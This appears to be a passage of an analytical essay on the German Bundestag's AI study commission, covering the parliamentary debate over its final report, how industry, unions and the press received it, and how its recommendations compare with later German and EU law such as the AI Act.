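The AfD did not want foreign companies or the German government to have the power to suppress opinions. Felser said that Twitter had temporarily blocked the sitting US president on election day, and an SPD member called out that it had been right to do so. The AfD's position is hard to reconcile with the Greens' demand, because any binding rule on what platforms show gives the state some influence over that content.

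### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack people without a human making the decision. The group on government agreed that the international community should outlaw them (*Ächtung*), but disagreed on whether negotiations should aim for a ban. The lack of a generally accepted definition made its discussions harder (p. 194).

The difference matters because *Ächtung* can mean a political condemnation as well as a legal prohibition, so states could jointly declare such weapons unacceptable without binding themselves to give them up. Sitte told the Bundestag that the term was common in international negotiations but much too vague. The Left wanted the commission to demand an immediate ban from the German government and to make this the starting point for negotiations. Some of the Greens applauded, and no later speaker answered Sitte.

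The weaker word is defensible because states that refuse a treaty may still accept a declaration, and a ban is hard to enforce if its parties do not agree on which weapons it covers. Sitte's side could reply that a declaration without legal force is unlikely to stop a state that sees a military advantage, and that governments have little reason to settle on a definition until they are negotiating a binding agreement.

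Readers of the English summary would not notice any of this, because the translators translated the aim as a "ban". Schröder, a member of the commission, also took the compromise to mean more than the group had agreed. He rated ver.di's demand for a ban on autonomous weapons as fully met, although the group was divided on this point, according to the passage that he and Röspel reprint.

### Public involvement and format

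Sitte accused the majority of delaying public involvement for at least a year and a half. She said the commission had involved the public only once it had results, and that this must never happen again in a Bundestag study commission. Christmann agreed that the online consultation had come far too late, and Brandenburg thought more participation would have been good.

The dates support them. The commission opened its digital platform about a year and a half into its work, after the business group had summarised its preliminary results. The pandemic does not explain why the commission waited so long to consult the public.

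Brandenburg also criticised the report's form. He said the members had discussed high technology for two years and then produced 800 pages of low technology, on paper. He blamed the decision that set up the commission, which had led it to write for parliament rather than the public. If he could start again, he said, he would choose a more modern format and aim for more effect outside the Bundestag.

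Sauer disagreed and called the report well written and suitable for a wide readership, because every project group had supplied a summary and the members had drafted only about 500 of the pages themselves. That is still a long book. The summaries were probably more useful to most readers, but they leave out much of the reasoning behind the recommendations.

### Approval, abstention and Kolbe's appeal

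The AfD voted for the report in the commission and added several opinions of its own. The AfD's Felser nevertheless called the text the lowest common denominator of all the groups and a first step on a long road. The FDP's Brandenburg was more positive about compromise, which he called a value in itself in a democracy. He said his party had used dissents sparingly because it made no sense to seek agreement for two years and then write a treatise on how they would have done everything better.

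Kluckert accused the AfD of practically refusing to work. She said its members had not written a line or taken part in any discussion in the project group she had led. Jongen called out that this was unbelievable, but in his own speech he said only that he and two colleagues had contributed a little. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* shows that the AfD had seats in the project groups, but a list of members doesn't show how much they did.

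Four speakers from the CDU/CSU and FDP criticised the Left for abstaining. Kluckert thought the abstention especially regrettable because the commission had accepted so many of the Left's demands. Durz did not object to the Left's many dissents but could not understand why it was unable to approve the report as well. Biadacz said he would have preferred a clear yes or no. Jan Korte and Jessica Tatti of the Left interjected that a group may have its own opinion and need not agree with the others on everything.

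The critics were asking for something the procedure did not require. A study commission allows dissents so that members can take part without endorsing all of its work, and abstaining lets them do the same with the report as a whole. The Left had objected to the report's economic direction, which is hard to correct through dissents on single passages.

Daniela Kolbe, who had chaired the commission, opened the debate with an appeal to the specialist committees. She told the politicians responsible for health, economic affairs, research, labour, transport, culture, Europe and the budget to read the report. She said the commission had reached an exceptional degree of consensus on health, and that the report was required reading for economic policymakers. She expected the Bundestag to implement the recommendations quickly.

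No group had tabled a motion, so the Bundestag had nothing to vote on. Wolfgang Schäuble, who was presiding, declared that the Bundestag had taken note of the report and called the next item. The committees could decide for themselves whether to act on the report.

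## How was the report received, and what came of its recommendations?

The report seems to have caused little stir outside parliament, and much of the response came from organisations with a seat on the commission. The timing was unlucky, as the report was handed over on 28 October 2020, the
day Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the German states agreed on a partial lockdown against Covid-19. Futurium gave the report one sentence and a link. *The AI-Study Commission published its final report*, a notice from the Munich robotics institute MIRMI, repeated the call for values to guide the development of AI. The institute's acting director, Sami Haddadin, had been one of the commission's experts.

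### Industry, union and press

The digital industry association Bitkom (2020) praised the report on the day of the handover. Its president, Achim Berg, called the report a mammoth work with a unique overview of AI, and a reference work of lasting value. Bitkom's members would have to comply with any new AI rules, and its executive Susanne Dehmel had helped write the report.

Berg was more selective about the content. He wanted to replace data minimisation with "data availability and data sovereignty". The main text did not propose this, though the CDU/CSU's dissent came close to it. He also said that demands for a separate AI law went in completely the wrong direction, and that rules for high-risk uses should build on each sector's existing rules. On this point he agreed with the main text.

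Bitkom had already been campaigning against risk classes. Its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* of April 2020 complained that the Data Ethics Commission saw potential harm even in a drinks machine's algorithm. The example is weak, because the lowest level of the proposed scheme carried no special rules. Bitkom also worried that bureaucracy would work against the government's AI strategy, and it described the German debate as driven mostly by fear. Six months later, Berg said that two thirds of Germans saw AI mainly as an opportunity.

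Lothar Schröder assessed the report from the employees' side. His former union, ver.di, had drawn up 21 demands on AI, and in the edition by Schröder and Röspel he gave each one a traffic-light colour. Fifteen were green, four were yellow and two were red (training leave and whistleblower protection). The yellow demands were a data protection law for employees, a fair distribution of work, a legal right to lifelong training, and stronger social insurance with contributions from platforms.

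Some of the green marks are generous. One is for the demand that AI create more jobs than it destroys, which no report can bring about. Another is for a binding check for dangers before any AI system is used, although the general report recommended requirements only for high-risk applications. The score is better evidence that the commission shared ver.di's aims than that it proposed rules to achieve them. One of the red marks also turned out not to matter much, because a 2019 EU directive required Germany to protect whistleblowers, and a German law has done so since July 2023.

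AI was changing how newsrooms produce and distribute articles, so journalists had their own interest in the report. In *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, Hoffmann (2020) found the commission's answers on journalism unconvincing. She objected that the media group suggested a digital tax without explaining what it should look like. The members had also failed to agree on an "algorithm TÜV", an inspection body named after the organisations that test German cars. The SPD had wanted it to prevent discrimination by software that assesses creditworthiness or job applicants.

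Hoffmann's complaint about the tax is fair, but her claim that none of the project groups developed concrete measures goes too far. A lawmaker could draft a bill from the proposed limits on upload filters or from the health group's plan for releasing patient data.

The report drew at least one response in a specialist journal, *Wirtschaftsinformatik & Management*. In a two-page article, *Ist die künstliche Intelligenz (KI) ein trojanisches Pferd für Demokratie*, Bülchmann (2021) asked whether AI was a Trojan horse for democracy and personal freedom.

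The preliminary findings on health already had eager supporters ten months before the final report was handed over. TMF (2019), an association for networked medical research whose members need patient data from many hospitals, welcomed them and asked for quick talks on a uniform data protection practice across Germany. Bitkom (2019) urged politicians to start implementing the proposals the next day.

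### The government's AI strategy

In early 2020 Anna Christmann and other Greens sent the government 30 written questions, 25 of them about the preliminary findings on business, government and health. For most of the proposals, they asked which part of the government would carry them out and how much money it would have. They did not want the recommendations to be ignored, as those of the earlier commission on the internet and digital society had been.

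In *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), the federal government answered all 25 questions together by declining to comment, because it did not want to pre-empt the final report, the Bundestag's debate or the revision of its 2018 AI strategy. But it promised that all available recommendations from relevant bodies would feed into the revision.

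The timetable made this promise hard to keep. The government intended to finish the revision in the first half of 2020, but the final report was not due until after the summer break. On that schedule, the preliminary findings would have come too early for the government to consider and the final report too late. The revision took longer than planned, and the cabinet adopted it on 2 December 2020, five weeks after the commission handed over its final report.

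The revised strategy (Bundesregierung, 2020) has much in common with the report. It concentrates new initiatives on pandemic control, sustainability and European cooperation, and aims to make responsible AI for the common good a trademark of "AI Made in Europe". However, its introduction describes the strategy as the result of seven forums with experts from business, research, politics and society, and does not mention the study commission. The largest change was an increase in planned federal spending on AI up to 2025, from €3 billion to €5 billion, which the coalition had decided on in June 2020.

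Bitkom (2020) criticised the strategy on the day it was adopted for lacking clear priorities and measurable targets. Many of the commission's recommendations had the same weakness, so following them more closely would not have helped much.

According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), the government told the research committee in May 2021 that its revised AI strategy had already taken the commission's recommendations into account. The committee's record contains no example of a measure that the government adopted or changed because of them. The claim is plausible, since officials had been able to read half of the preliminary findings for almost a year, but a government would be expected to tell a parliamentary committee this.

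Several research policies that match the report's recommendations were under way before it appeared. The government told the committee that it would make funding for five university AI centres permanent, with the federal government and the states concerned each paying half of the €100 million a year. The commission had asked for permanent support for basic research at universities, but an international advisory board had already reviewed the centres' long-term plans in 2018.

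The opposition was more worried about the pace of spending. The Greens reported that the government had paid out only €137 million in 2020, and calculated that at this rate it would need 35 years to spend the €5 billion. The government replied that a project usually receives only about 10 percent of its total funding in the first year. This explains the slow start for the money added in June 2020, but is much less convincing for the €3 billion planned since 2018.

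### A motion based on the recommendations

The committee was meeting to discuss an FDP motion, with Mario Brandenburg as first signatory, that called on the government to take 18 measures. Several of them repeat the commission's preliminary recommendations almost word for word, as a comparison with the Greens' 2020 questions shows. Both texts include proposals to change competition law to give firms more control over their own data, set clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms, and make cooperation in the digital economy legally safer. The wording on start-up clusters and venture capital also matches closely.

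All five other groups voted against the motion in committee, including four that had approved the commission's report. The SPD said the government was already meeting some of the demands. The Greens objected that the motion lacked a European initiative, and they did not want separate German rules. Governing parties in Germany rarely support opposition motions, so the vote is poor evidence of what they thought of the recommendations.

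The SPD had a point, at least on competition law. In January 2021, an amended act gave the Federal Cartel Office new powers over the largest platforms and allowed firms to ask the office for a decision on planned cooperation with competitors. The economics ministry had published a draft a year earlier, so the commission was recommending something already under way.

### Risk classes and the EU's AI Act

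Later laws that resemble the report raise the same problem of timing. The most important is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and settled the dispute over risk classes. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Companies that develop high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide on access to social benefits, must manage the risks, keep documentation, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy and robustness. The Act also requires disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and places no new duties on most other applications.

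The SPD and the Left had wanted risk classes fixed in advance, as in the EU's AI Act. But the Act also reflects the CDU/CSU's point about context, because it mostly classifies systems by their use rather than their technique. A system in a listed field can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow task and poses no significant risk. The Act largely follows the commission's main text in concentrating requirements on high-risk applications, but it is a general AI law, whereas the main text favoured sector rules.

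This agreement came about mainly because the study commission had followed the European Commission's lead. When the European Commission presented its AI package in 2021, it traced the package to its own White Paper of February 2020, published eight months before the German report. The report's recommendation of a uniform European strategy on risks also started from that White Paper. The German government could have used this recommendation in the negotiations on the AI Act, but when it explained its position to the research committee in May 2021, it referred to its ministries' part in the consultation on the White Paper. It wanted European rules that varied by application and did not hinder innovation.

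The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisory authorities. A draft law that the digital ministry published in September 2025 gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy. Existing authorities would remain responsible for sectors such as finance, much as the study commission had wanted.

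### Liability

The commission had seen no urgent need for special liability rules. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive partly contradicts that view. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so manufacturers must pay for damage caused by a defect even if they were not at fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, provided this is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date.

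The study commission had relied on technical standards to make AI systems traceable, whereas the directive also helps people injured by systems that are not traceable. But the EU reformed its general product liability law instead of creating a liability law for AI. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The outcome was therefore closer to the study commission's opposition to special rules than to its confidence in the existing ones. The European Commission had again started first, with a report on gaps in product liability that accompanied the White Paper.

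### Works councils

The Works Council Modernisation Act of June 2021 added rules on AI to German co-determination law. An employer must inform the works council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes. If the council must assess the introduction or use of AI, the law presumes that it needs an outside expert, whom the employer pays. The council's existing rights over guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals also apply when AI is used to draw them up.

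The act does less than the project group on work had wanted. An expert can help a works council understand a learning system, but the council gets no general say in the system's purpose, configuration or further development. The group had also recommended a right to initiate training. Under the act, either side can call in a conciliation board if talks on training fail, but the board cannot impose a solution.

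The coalition had already promised to strengthen works councils' role in training in its agreement of early 2018, before the commission existed. The commission more plausibly influenced the provisions on AI, because the labour ministry produced its draft about two months after the commission handed over its report. But the SPD ran the ministry and might well have proposed these provisions without the report.

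### Health data

The health group's plan relied on patients choosing to release their data. In July 2020 the Bundestag passed a law that would also let patients choose to release data from their electronic records for research, starting in 2023. The Health Data Use Act of March 2024 reversed this approach, and data from the records are to become available for research unless the patient objects.

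If patients have to opt in, many will not, and those who do may differ from the rest in age, education or health, which can distort a medical AI system trained on their data. Giving patients a right to object instead produces more complete data, but it protects only those who know about the right. The commission gave more weight to the patient's decision than the law now does.

The act's organisational provisions are closer to the report. A central office helps researchers find health data and apply for access, and one data protection authority can take the lead when a project involves several states. This should reduce the delays that TMF and the health group complained about, although the sixteen state hospital laws remain.

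Hospitals also received more money for information technology. A federal law that took effect in the week of the handover provided up to €4.3 billion, including contributions from the states and hospitals. The coalition had already agreed on this one-off programme in June 2020. The total was less than two years of the extra spending that the health group's recommendation implied.

### The premise about human-like AI

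The commission's decision to leave human-like AI aside has held up less well than many of its recommendations. In November 2022, two years after the commission delivered its report, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could translate, write essays and program without separate training for each task. By 2026 AI systems were doing much of the work of professional programmers and proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

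Hoffmann, otherwise a critic of the report, shared the commission's view, writing that a machine could produce a weather report but not a clever commentary or gripping reportage. The systems she described assembled simple blocks of text from well-structured data on weather, sport and share prices. Today's language models can write a commentary without such data, though they still cannot witness events for reportage.

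The commission's preference for sector rules depends most on the premise that developers know how their systems will be used. A company that makes software for detecting tumours knows that hospitals will use it and can follow the rules for medical products, but the developer of a general language model cannot know whether a customer will use it to plan lessons or to screen job applicants. European lawmakers had the same difficulty with the AI Act. The first draft, from 2021, contained no separate rules for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament and the member states added them during the negotiations. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025.

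The general report's objection to public authorities using learning systems for discretionary decisions has held up better. A language model can now generate fluent reasons for a decision, but a court would still need the considerations that actually produced it, and the generated reasons may not match them.
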